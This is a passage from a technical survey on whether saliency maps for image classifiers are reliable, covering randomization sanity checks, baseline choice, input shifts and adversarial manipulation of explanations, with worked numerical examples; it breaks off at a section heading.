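Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. One popular version counts only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the matrix is

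$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\0.4&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Relevance that starts entirely at the first neuron, (1, 0), becomes (0.6, 0.4) one layer down. Relevance that starts entirely at the second, (0, 1), becomes (0.3, 0.7). If the same matrix applies at each layer, the two distributions are (0.444, 0.556) and (0.417, 0.583) after three layers, and (0.430, 0.570) and (0.428, 0.572) after five. The starting neuron might represent the class, in which case the choice of class hardly affects the result after five layers.

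In general, the columns of such a matrix all lie within a cone, and each further multiplication narrows it. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C=u\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting vector $r$,

$$Cr=(\gamma\cdot r)\,u ,$$

which always points along $u$. The last layers can change the size of the map or reverse its sign, but not its pattern, and the display software rescales the size anyway.

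The eight methods fall into four groups:

| Methods | Do the later layers affect the pattern? |
|---|---|
| LRP with positive contributions only, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop | Hardly. The proof applies. |
| PatternAttribution, and LRP with its usual weighting of positive and negative contributions | Hardly. This rests mainly on measurements. |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad | Hardly. These discard backward signals at the ReLUs, as in the analysis by Nie and colleagues. |
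| DeepLIFT | Yes. Positive and negative relevance can influence each other. |

Sixt and colleagues tested their explanation of why DeepLIFT avoids the problem by preventing positive and negative relevance from mixing. The altered method converged to a single pattern, like the others. Basic LRP, which keeps all the signs, also avoids the problem, because in a ReLU network it amounts to gradient times input.

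On VGG-16, the positive-only version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". When both maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them added up to less than 0.0004. Across 200 images, the structural similarity between the maps for the correct class and a random class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed because the usual test images contain only one object, and because people can always blame a puzzling map on the network.

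Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer one explanation for the maps produced by guided backpropagation, RectGrad, positive-only LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition. All four methods delete terms that would make the backward signal less like the activations of the layer below. The signal therefore comes to resemble those activations layer by layer, until at the input it resembles the image.

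Their derivation doesn't require Gaussian weights, only that the random filters are equally likely to point in any direction. The four filters in the two-pixel example don't meet this condition. A patch of (3, 1) excites the same two filters as (1, 0), so their average is still (1, 0), which doesn't point in the same direction as the patch. In a VGG-16 with random weights, Zheng and colleagues found that filters spread evenly over all directions reproduced the image as well as Gaussian ones, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did worse and distorted the colours.

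They also dispute that changes in the top layers can never affect the maps. When they set most of the top layers' weights to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. They argue that maps survive randomization because random weights still pass the image through. The experiment doesn't refute the proof by Sixt and colleagues, because setting most weights to zero can leave columns that don't overlap at all, a case the proof excludes.

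*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of saliency methods, lists modified backward rules as a common cause of failed sanity checks and gives guided backpropagation as its example.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input and integrated gradients use true gradients, so none of this applies to them. The image enters their maps as a factor. Consider a linear score $S(x)=w\cdot x$ with two pixels, $x=(10,\ 0.1)$:

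| | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, which are also the gradient map | (2, −1) | (−0.3, 0.8) |
| Pixel with the larger gradient, ignoring signs | First | Second |
| Gradient times input | (20, −0.1) | (−3, 0.08) |
| Pixel with the larger product, ignoring signs | First | First |

Randomizing the weights reverses the order of the gradients by magnitude, but not the order of the products of gradient and input. The first pixel is 100 times as bright as the second, so the second pixel's gradient would have to be more than 100 times as large as the first's to give it the larger product. Both products change sign, but a map of absolute values doesn't show this.

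Integrated gradients give exactly the same numbers here if the baseline is black. The gradient of a linear score is $w$ everywhere along the path, so

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-\bar{x})\odot w .$$

In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Adebayo and colleagues give half of this, $(x-\bar{x})\odot w/2$, because their integral contains an extra $\alpha$. The scores must add up to the change in the output. In the example, the trained network's output rises from 0 to 19.9. The full scores add up to 20 − 0.1 = 19.9, but the halved scores add up to only 9.95. Halving every score leaves the picture unchanged, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion that, for a random linear model, the gradient map is white noise and integrated gradients are a noisy copy of the image.

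Real images strengthen the effect because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, while a random network's gradients vary sharply from pixel to pixel. A viewer's eye smooths out that variation and sees the object, or more precisely, how far each pixel is from the baseline. A grey baseline would therefore make both black and white areas stand out.

Leaving out the multiplication by the input image keeps the image out of the map, but the map then shows the output's slope with respect to each pixel instead of each pixel's contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues defend the multiplication for this reason in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They acknowledge that it also makes maps sharper, and that nobody knew how much of the sharpness came from the image.

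Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend making the map both with and without the multiplier. When they did this for a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels, integrated gradients still showed the structure of the digit with the multiplier but looked random without it.

### Edges from a single random filter

Even a plain gradient map of an untrained network can show outlines, because the architecture alone responds to the structure of an image. Adebayo and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's finding that the features of one convolutional network with random weights were good enough to classify MNIST digits with a 2% error rate.

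To see how the architecture can produce edges, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter. It slides the filter across a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad (w*x)_{ij}=\sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1}w_{mn}\,x_{i-m,\,j-n}.$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient is

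$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1}a_{i+m,\,j+n}\,w_{mn}.$$

A pixel's brightness affects its gradient only by changing which of the nine ReLUs around it are on (1) or off (0). In a uniform region, the filter's output is the same everywhere, so the nine values are all 1 or all 0 and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some of the ReLUs may switch, which changes the gradient.

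A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Let the filter be $(w_{-1},w_0,w_1)=(-0.5,\ 0.9,\ -0.2)$, and let the brightness jump from 1 to 5, with the row continuing unchanged on both sides:

| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU on (1) or off (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
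| Gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The dark and bright regions both get 0.2, although one is five times as bright as the other, so only the edge stands out. An edge shows up only if the change in brightness is large enough to switch a ReLU, and with this filter a step from 1 to 1.3 would be too small. Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all behave like edge detectors on this network.

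They suggest only that "perhaps" something similar happens in deeper networks. The random network of Nie and colleagues casts doubt on this, because its gradient map was noise even though it also had a convolutional layer. The two results are compatible because the networks pass different signals backward. In the one-filter network, every ReLU receives the same positive signal, so nothing cancels and the gradient map is identical to the guided backpropagation map. In the network of Nie and colleagues, the signals have random signs, which scramble the pattern. Deep classifiers also have signals of both signs, and their gradient maps did change when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights. The one-filter network therefore shows that a map can contain edges without any training, but it doesn't explain why maps from a network like Inception v3 contain them.

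## Changing the map without changing the prediction

The randomization tests alter a network and check whether its saliency maps change too. Other researchers instead kept the prediction the same and checked whether the map also stayed the same. The map often changed, in some cases when they only recoded the pixels and in others when they added noise too faint for a person to see.

### Adding a constant to every pixel

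Kindermans and colleagues shifted every input by a constant and adjusted the network to compensate. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 2) and a bias of 0 has an output of 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 for the input (0, 1). Subtracting 1 from both values changes the input to (−1, 0), and raising the bias by 3 keeps the output at −1 + 0 + 3 = 2. The output also stays the same for every other input, because the shift always lowers the weighted sum by 3 and the new bias adds 3 back.

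In general, for a shift $m$ and a new bias $b'=b-w\cdot m$,

$$w\cdot(x+m)+b' = w\cdot x+b .$$

In a deep network only the biases of the first layer need adjusting, since every later layer then receives the same values as before. The weights and the gradient stay the same too. Gradient times input does not:

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
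| Gradient map | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |

Before the shift, the second input gets all the credit. Afterwards it gets none, and the first input gets a negative score. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should satisfy what they call input invariance, which means that the map should not change when a transformation of the input makes no difference to the model.

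"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tested several methods on MNIST digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons each that labelled 98.3% of the images correctly. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white in the original encoding, and from −1 to 0 in the shifted one.

| Method | Same map after the shift? |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes |
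| Gradient times input | No |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | No |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Yes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero as its reference point | No |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, reference point computed from the data (PatternAttribution) | Yes |

SmoothGrad matched whichever method it was wrapped around, because it only averages that method's maps.

Guided backpropagation passes this test even though it fails the weight randomization test. It passes because its map depends on the input only through the activations, which the adjusted biases keep the same. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with different weights could still produce different guided backpropagation maps, and different gradient maps, while making identical predictions.

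### What zero stands for

A good defense of the methods that failed is that a baseline of zeros represents a black image before the shift and a white one after it. Gradient times input has no explicit baseline, but Ancona and colleagues treat it as measuring each input's contribution relative to zero, so the same defense applies.

In the example, the original neuron outputs 0 for the input (0, 0), and the map (0, 2) accounts for the rise from 0 to 2. The shifted neuron outputs 3 for the input (0, 0), which now represents an all-white image, and the map (−1, 0) accounts for the drop from 3 to 2. Compared with the all-white image, the second pixel is unchanged and the first is darker by 1, which lowers the output by 1. Both maps are correct, but each is relative to a different reference image.

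This also explains why the black baseline worked. Kindermans and colleagues filled it with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 in the original encoding and −1 in the shifted one. The baseline shifted with the images, so the difference between each image and the baseline stayed the same.

They then found a shift that also changes the maps made with a black baseline. They added a picture of a checkered box to every digit, instead of the same number to every pixel, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. The checks appeared in the maps because the baseline has the same value at every pixel, so subtracting it can't remove a pattern. A shift of (1, 0) has the same effect on the single neuron. The input becomes (1, 1), the bias drops to −1, and the output is still 2. If the lowest pixel value in the dataset is still 0, the baseline is still (0, 0), and integrated gradients now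 give (1, 2) instead of (0, 2).

With gradient times input, a suitable shift can produce any map at all, provided that no slope is zero. To get a chosen map $\hat{s}$ for an image $x$, add

$$m=\frac{\hat{s}}{\partial S_c/\partial x}-x ,$$

where the division is entry by entry. The shifted image multiplied by the gradient is then exactly $\hat{s}$. For the neuron above, a shift of (5, 1.5) gives the map (5, 5), and a bias of −8 keeps the output at 2. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the chosen map and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat showed up in the maps from gradient times input, integrated gradients with either baseline, and Deep Taylor Decomposition with a zero reference point. Only PatternAttribution resisted, because it computes its reference point from how the data vary, and a constant picture doesn't vary.

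The reply survives even this for integrated gradients, if the baseline receives the same shift as the images:

$$(x+m)-(\bar{x}+m)=x-\bar{x}.$$

The checkered box therefore defeats one way of choosing the baseline, filling it with the lowest pixel value, but not the formula. This distinction doesn't much help someone who receives a network and its data without knowing how an engineer prepared them. Kindermans and colleagues agree that normalizing the data to undo the shift would have fixed many of the methods, but they point out that this works only case by case. They add that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but people may not notice a comparable distortion in a model of speech or text.

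Zero has an obvious meaning in some problems, such as Ancona and colleagues' example of a forecast based on two investments, where it means that nobody invested anything. The meaning of a zero pixel depends on the encoding, and for some other measurements zero is far from neutral. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would give it no importance because it equals the baseline.

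For images, the same article compares several alternatives to a single-colour baseline, and each has a drawback. The valid image farthest from the input avoids denying credit to pixels that match the baseline, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy of the input gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise may match the input at some pixels, which then get no credit unless one averages over many baselines.

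Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, find no general solution in the literature for choosing a baseline. They propose one on the decision boundary, where the network's output favours neither class, but tested it only on synthetic data. Their definition also changes what the baseline represents, from an input without features to one with an ambiguous classification.

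### Small changes to the image

The constant shift requires access to the network's biases. Ghorbani and colleagues left the network alone and altered only the image. They call an interpretation fragile if someone can produce an image that looks the same and gets the same label but has a substantially different map. Finding such an image is an optimization problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(E(x),E(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i,\ \text{and the same predicted label.}$$

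Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $D$ measures how different the two maps are, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any one pixel value. Most of the reported results use $\epsilon=8$, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network had labelled correctly. The first test, a control, moved each pixel value up or down by 8 at random. Even this random change reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after to less than 30% for all three methods.

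Despite that figure, the maps still had a good deal in common, since two unrelated maps of a 50,000-pixel photograph would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise didn't substantially change the overall shape of the maps. It mostly reshuffled importance among nearby pixels, which matters much less to someone looking at the whole map than to someone reading individual pixels.

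Deliberate changes to the image altered the maps far more. One kind lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position, which produced the most visible changes. A third kind moved importance to a chosen region. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the altered maps highlighted a cloud above the truck, although the network still labelled the picture correctly. Integrated gradients were the hardest to alter, probably because they average slopes along a path, so a small change to the image has to affect many of those slopes at once.

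The same problem affects influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training examples affected it most. Ghorbani and colleagues applied them to a network that told roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy, and changed each pixel value in 200 test images by at most 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training examples stayed in the top five. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while the most influential examples changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. Random noise had a milder effect here, lowering the rank correlation of the influences to about 0.8.

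### Why a small change has a large effect

A gradient map consists of slopes, so it changes when the slopes change. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, records how fast they do. Its entry $H_{ij}=\partial^2 S_c/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x+\delta)-\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x)\approx H\delta .$$

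A linear score has a Hessian of zero, and its gradient map is the same for every image. Fragility therefore requires some curvature, and Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a large number of pixels makes it worse. They take the simplest curved score, $S(x)=g(w\cdot x)$, in which a curved function $g$ follows a weighted sum. Each slope then changes, relative to its original size, by

$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;w\cdot\delta .$$

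$w\cdot\delta$ is largest when each pixel with a positive weight rises by $\epsilon$ and each pixel with a negative weight falls by $\epsilon$. It then equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $d$ weights all have the same size and together form a vector of length 1, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and about 390 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,000. Imperceptible changes to individual pixels therefore add up to more in larger images. Ghorbani and colleagues did find the CIFAR-10 maps harder to alter than the ImageNet maps, but they used a different network for CIFAR-10, so the number of pixels may not be the only reason.

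However, this simple score can't explain the moving highlights. Every slope changes by the same factor, so the pixels keep their order, and a map rescaled to a fixed total looks the same. The change that affects the map most also affects the prediction most. The pixels can change order while the output stays the same only if the network has at least two neurons with different weights. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a two-layer network that the direction in image space that changes the map fastest can differ from the one that changes the score fastest. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the directions can be at right angles.

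Networks with ReLUs need one more step, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. The latter is exactly true of the gradient map, which stays fixed within each linear piece and jumps at the boundaries between pieces.

A network that outputs the larger of two positive inputs has one such crease:

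$$S(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

| Input | Output | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1.01 | (1, 0) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) |

The two inputs differ by only 0.01 in each entry and give the same output, but all the importance has moved from the first entry to the second. A deep network has so many creases that an image is rarely far from one.

### Maps made to order

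In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made a map match a target they chose, rather than only disturbing it. In their best-known picture, the map of a slightly altered photograph spells out a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated.

They searched for an altered image $x'$ that makes the following sum small:

$$\lVert E(x')-E_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert S(x')-S(x)\rVert^2 .$$

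The first term rewards a map close to the target, the second rewards an unchanged output, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to preserve the probabilities of all the classes, a stricter condition than that of Ghorbani and colleagues, who fixed only the label.

The experiments tested six explanation methods, each on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. One photograph in each pair was altered so that its map would match the other's. For example, a picture of a dog was given the map of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, though the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. The predicted labels never changed, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. The main experiments used VGG-16, and three other architectures gave comparable results.

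The six methods were the gradient map, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. Three of these had withstood the constant shift, and guided backpropagation maps hardly change when a network's top layers are randomized. A map can therefore fail to reflect most of what a network has learned and still be easy to manipulate through the image.

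Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. All the images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. The more sharply the surface bends, the more a small move along it can turn the gradient while the output stays constant. In the example of the larger input, the points with an output of 1.01 form a right-angled corner, where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

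To put a limit on this effect, they replaced each ReLU with a softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the bend and the closer the curve to a ReLU. Let $h$ be the gradient map rescaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby images on the same surface. As long as the gradient doesn't come too close to zero,

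$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. For a real ReLU network, $\beta$ is infinite and the bound allows any change at all. An upper bound can't show that the map of a given network will change a lot, only that nothing in the theorem prevents it. The theorem also covers only the gradient map, although the experiments suggest that something similar holds for the other methods.

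*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) shows that retraining a model, without altering the image, can change its saliency maps while leaving its accuracy nearly intact.

### Smoothing and its price

Because the bound shrinks with $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing ReLUs with softplus curves when computing the map, but leaving the network unchanged for predictions. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well. On manipulated images, the smoothed method produced maps close to the originals. When the researchers attacked the smoothed method directly, the resulting maps were less close to their targets. SmoothGrad protected the maps about equally well, and for a network with a single layer the two methods are mathematically almost the same. But SmoothGrad needs a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy, typically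 10 to 50 of them, while the softplus version needs only one.

The price is that the map now describes a different function. With a $\beta$ of 1, the network that outputs the larger input gives these maps:

| Input | Original gradient map | Smoothed gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | (1, 0) | (0.5025, 0.4975) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | (0, 1) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

The smoothed map barely changes. However, it gives the second input nearly half the importance at (1.01, 1.00), where raising that input slightly has no effect on the real output. The smoothed map is arguably a better description of the wider neighbourhood, in which either input may be the larger, but it is a worse description of how the network arrived at this particular output. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) makes the general point that methods that smooth a map after training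 explain a smoother substitute for the network, and the smoother the substitute, the less faithful the map is to the original.

Another option is to make the network smoother rather than replace the map. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested constraining the network's curvature during training, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) explores a version of this that starts from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training made the maps sparser and less sensitive to changes in the input, but less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Smoothing the feature maps inside the network during training reduced this instability. People also rated the resulting explanations as more trustworthy, though such ratings measure plausibility. The training produces a different network, so it can't help explain one already in use.

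### What a fragile map proves

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the maps in their results can change this easily and still be faithful. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular image. The altered image is a different image, and the map correctly measures the sensitivity there. If the two maps differ widely, the network's sensitivity also differs widely between the two images, so the instability is in the network.

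The network that outputs the larger input shows that a gradient map can be both fragile and faithful. At (1.01, 1.00) the first input alone determines the output, and at (1.00, 1.01) the second alone does. The gradient map shows this correctly at both points, and any map that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of them. The two points need different explanations because the same output comes from a different input at each, so the objection to fragile maps is mistaken here in assuming that similar points should have similar explanations.

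Stability is no evidence of faithfulness either. A method that highlights the centre of every photograph would be perfectly stable but unrelated to the network. This is a problem for scores that reward stability alone, such as the one proposed in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which falls as a map drifts under small random changes to the input. That score exposes methods whose output is mostly noise, but it would also penalise an accurate map of an unstable network and give a perfect score to the method that always highlights the centre.

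The defence by Ghorbani and colleagues doesn't cover every method in these experiments. It relies on the map giving the correct slope both before and after the manipulation, which a guided backpropagation map can't do because it isn't the gradient of any function. The defence doesn't cover the constant shift either. The shift changes the meaning of the baseline but leaves the network's computation the same from the first layer's activations onward, so an unstable network can't have caused the map to change.

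Even for gradient maps, the defence establishes less than it may seem to, because being right about the slopes may be a very narrow kind of faithfulness. When Dombrowski and colleagues gave an image of a dog the map of a cat, the gradient map was still an accurate list of slopes. Yet it would be odd to say that the network now recognized the dog by pixels arranged like a cat. The experiment held the output constant but didn't track the activations inside the network, so it doesn't show how much of the computation had changed. A slope describes only the immediate surroundings of one image. In a network whose slopes change abruptly at many points, those surroundings may be so small that the slope reveals little about how the network reached its answer.

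A fragile map is a problem for anyone who has to act on it, whatever causes the fragility. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical and get the same diagnosis but their maps point to different places, the doctor can't rely on either map to place the needle, even if both are accurate. Recomputing the map for a few slightly noisy copies of the scan would reveal some of this instability, but not whether the network or the explanation method causes it. This check could also miss instability that appears only when someone deliberately alters the scan.

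## What passing or failing a randomization test shows

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that saliency methods that fail their randomization tests are unsuitable for debugging a model. Later studies found exceptions to this, and also found that a method can pass the tests without being faithful.

### When two networks should have the same map

A trained network and a random one can have similar saliency maps for two reasons. The method may ignore the weights, or both networks may respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the second reason could explain the results on MNIST, where each image is a digit on a black background. If a random network responds to anything in the image, it responds to the digit, so a map that highlights the digit could be correct for both networks. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet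 photographs, which typically show one object near the centre.

They call this confounding by the task. A task here is a set of images with labels, and it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers make maps for. To remove the effect, they average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \Pr(t\mid x)\,\big(E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big).$$

$M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network, and $\Pr(t\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ came from task $t$. The original test considers only the natural task for each dataset. But the same picture of the digit 3 can belong to several tasks, and networks trained on different tasks may need different parts of the picture.

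Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, produced maps that depended on the network in all three of their experiments. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell complete digits from damaged ones. For a complete digit, this network's map clearly differed from a random network's, although an ordinary digit classifier's map hardly differs from a random network's.

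In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. On the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and acorn, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the object from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a network on these pairs until its accuracy was about 77%. In an example with an espresso, the fine-tuned network's saliency map highlighted only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from the same network before fine-tuning highlighted both photographs.

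Plain gradient maps and guided backpropagation did equally well on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the randomization tests to prefer plain gradients. Their evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but a few examples are enough to refute invariance to the weights, because a method that ignored the weights would have given the same map for the network that names shapes and the one that names digits.

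But the examples don't contradict Nie and colleagues' analysis. The networks in each comparison could differ in their lower layers as well as their upper ones, and guided backpropagation responds to the lower layers. None of the experiments compared the maps for two classes in one network, which is where guided backpropagation does worst. Failing on ordinary photographs is also a practical problem, however well the method does on paired images. An engineer who debugs a bird classifier on pictures of single birds learns little from maps that look the same whether or not training worked.

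### What survives when the upper layers are random

Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful map of such a partly random network should keep part of the original map's pattern.

A network whose upper layers have been randomized can be written as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ does. Suppose $\phi$ passes on the first two pixels of an image and ignores the third, and $g$ is a weighted sum of those two pixels, with weights 2 and −1 after training and −0.3 and 0.8 after randomization. For the image (1, 1, 1), gradient times input gives (2, −1, 0) with the trained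 weights and (−0.3, 0.8, 0) with the random ones. The first two scores change, but the third stays at zero because that pixel affects neither network.

These shared zeros raise the unsigned rank correlation between two correct maps, just as the black pixels of MNIST did in Sundararajan and Taly's objection.

Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16, $\phi$, and randomized the rest five times. Before and after randomization, their layer-wise relevance propagation maps highlighted faces, the outline of a fish and a golf ball, and gave little importance to lakes and grass. A map of $\phi$'s output alone, made without any class score, already gave little importance to the lake and the grass.

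The pixels that $\phi$ does respond to also tend to keep their relative importance. Suppose a neuron in the first random layer receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and every large one is at least $K$ times every small one. If the large ones together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\Big(K\sqrt{n_L/n_S}\Big).$$

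With $K=10$, this probability is about 3% when large and small activations are equally common, and about 9% when there are nine small activations for every large one. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks and found them to be low. Regions with strong activations therefore tend to dominate the map whatever the random weights above them. The theorem covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues extend it to a whole network based on the maps they observed.

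A third kind of persistence occurs in ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. Their skip connections carry a block's input $h$ past the block and add it to the result:

$$h \;\to\; h+F(h;\theta).$$

Randomizing the weights $\theta$ changes only the second term. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the output of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. The map barely changed, and a faithful map shouldn't have changed much, because the network was still doing nearly the same thing. When they separated the map into two parts, the part that came through the skip connection stayed practically the same, while the weaker part that came through the random layer changed.

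This defence justifies some similarity between maps, but not a map that stays the same while the class scores change. It also doesn't apply to the methods whose maps Sixt and colleagues found to be nearly identical for a cat and a dog, because that network was fully trained.

### Noise passes easily

A map can also change under randomization for reasons that have nothing to do with faithfulness. The second factor of SSIM contains the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ of two patches, and Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when it is zero. It is then at most

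$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}.$$

For pictures with values from 0 to 1, $c_2$ is usually 0.0009. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, so two unrelated noise maps have an expected SSIM of at most about 0.005. A method that produced only noise would therefore get an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues show that the rank correlation and the mean squared difference have the same problem.

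A hypothetical method could add up all the weights of a network, use the sum to seed a random number generator, and return the random numbers as a map. The map would be reproducible for a given network, but changing a single weight would change it completely. The method would therefore pass the cascading test at the first step, even though its maps explain nothing.

In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so sharply from one pixel to the next that gradient maps resemble noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. The gradients are still correct slopes of the network's output, but when a gradient map changes completely after randomization, the similarity score can't separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the noise.

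Binder and colleagues compared the randomization results with those of an occlusion test. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 regions that a map scored highest, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On the randomization test, guided backpropagation had done worse than those three methods.

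In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) also found that guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients, using a different replacement value for the pixels. They set the highest-scoring pixels to the image's mean value and measured the drop in the class score on a ResNet-18. On their scale, where higher is better, guided backpropagation reached 1.757 and integrated gradients 1.226, compared with 1.067 for replacing pixels in random order.

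An occlusion result doesn't override a randomization result, because a map can do well on occlusion without depending much on the network. The outline of a bird matters to almost any network that recognizes birds, so a method that always highlights outlines will often pick pixels that matter. Blurring also does the most damage at edges. Neither comparison included an edge detector, which might have done well too. A method that always highlights outlines would be least reliable for a network that relies on something unexpected, which is the kind an engineer most needs to find.

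### Passing by design

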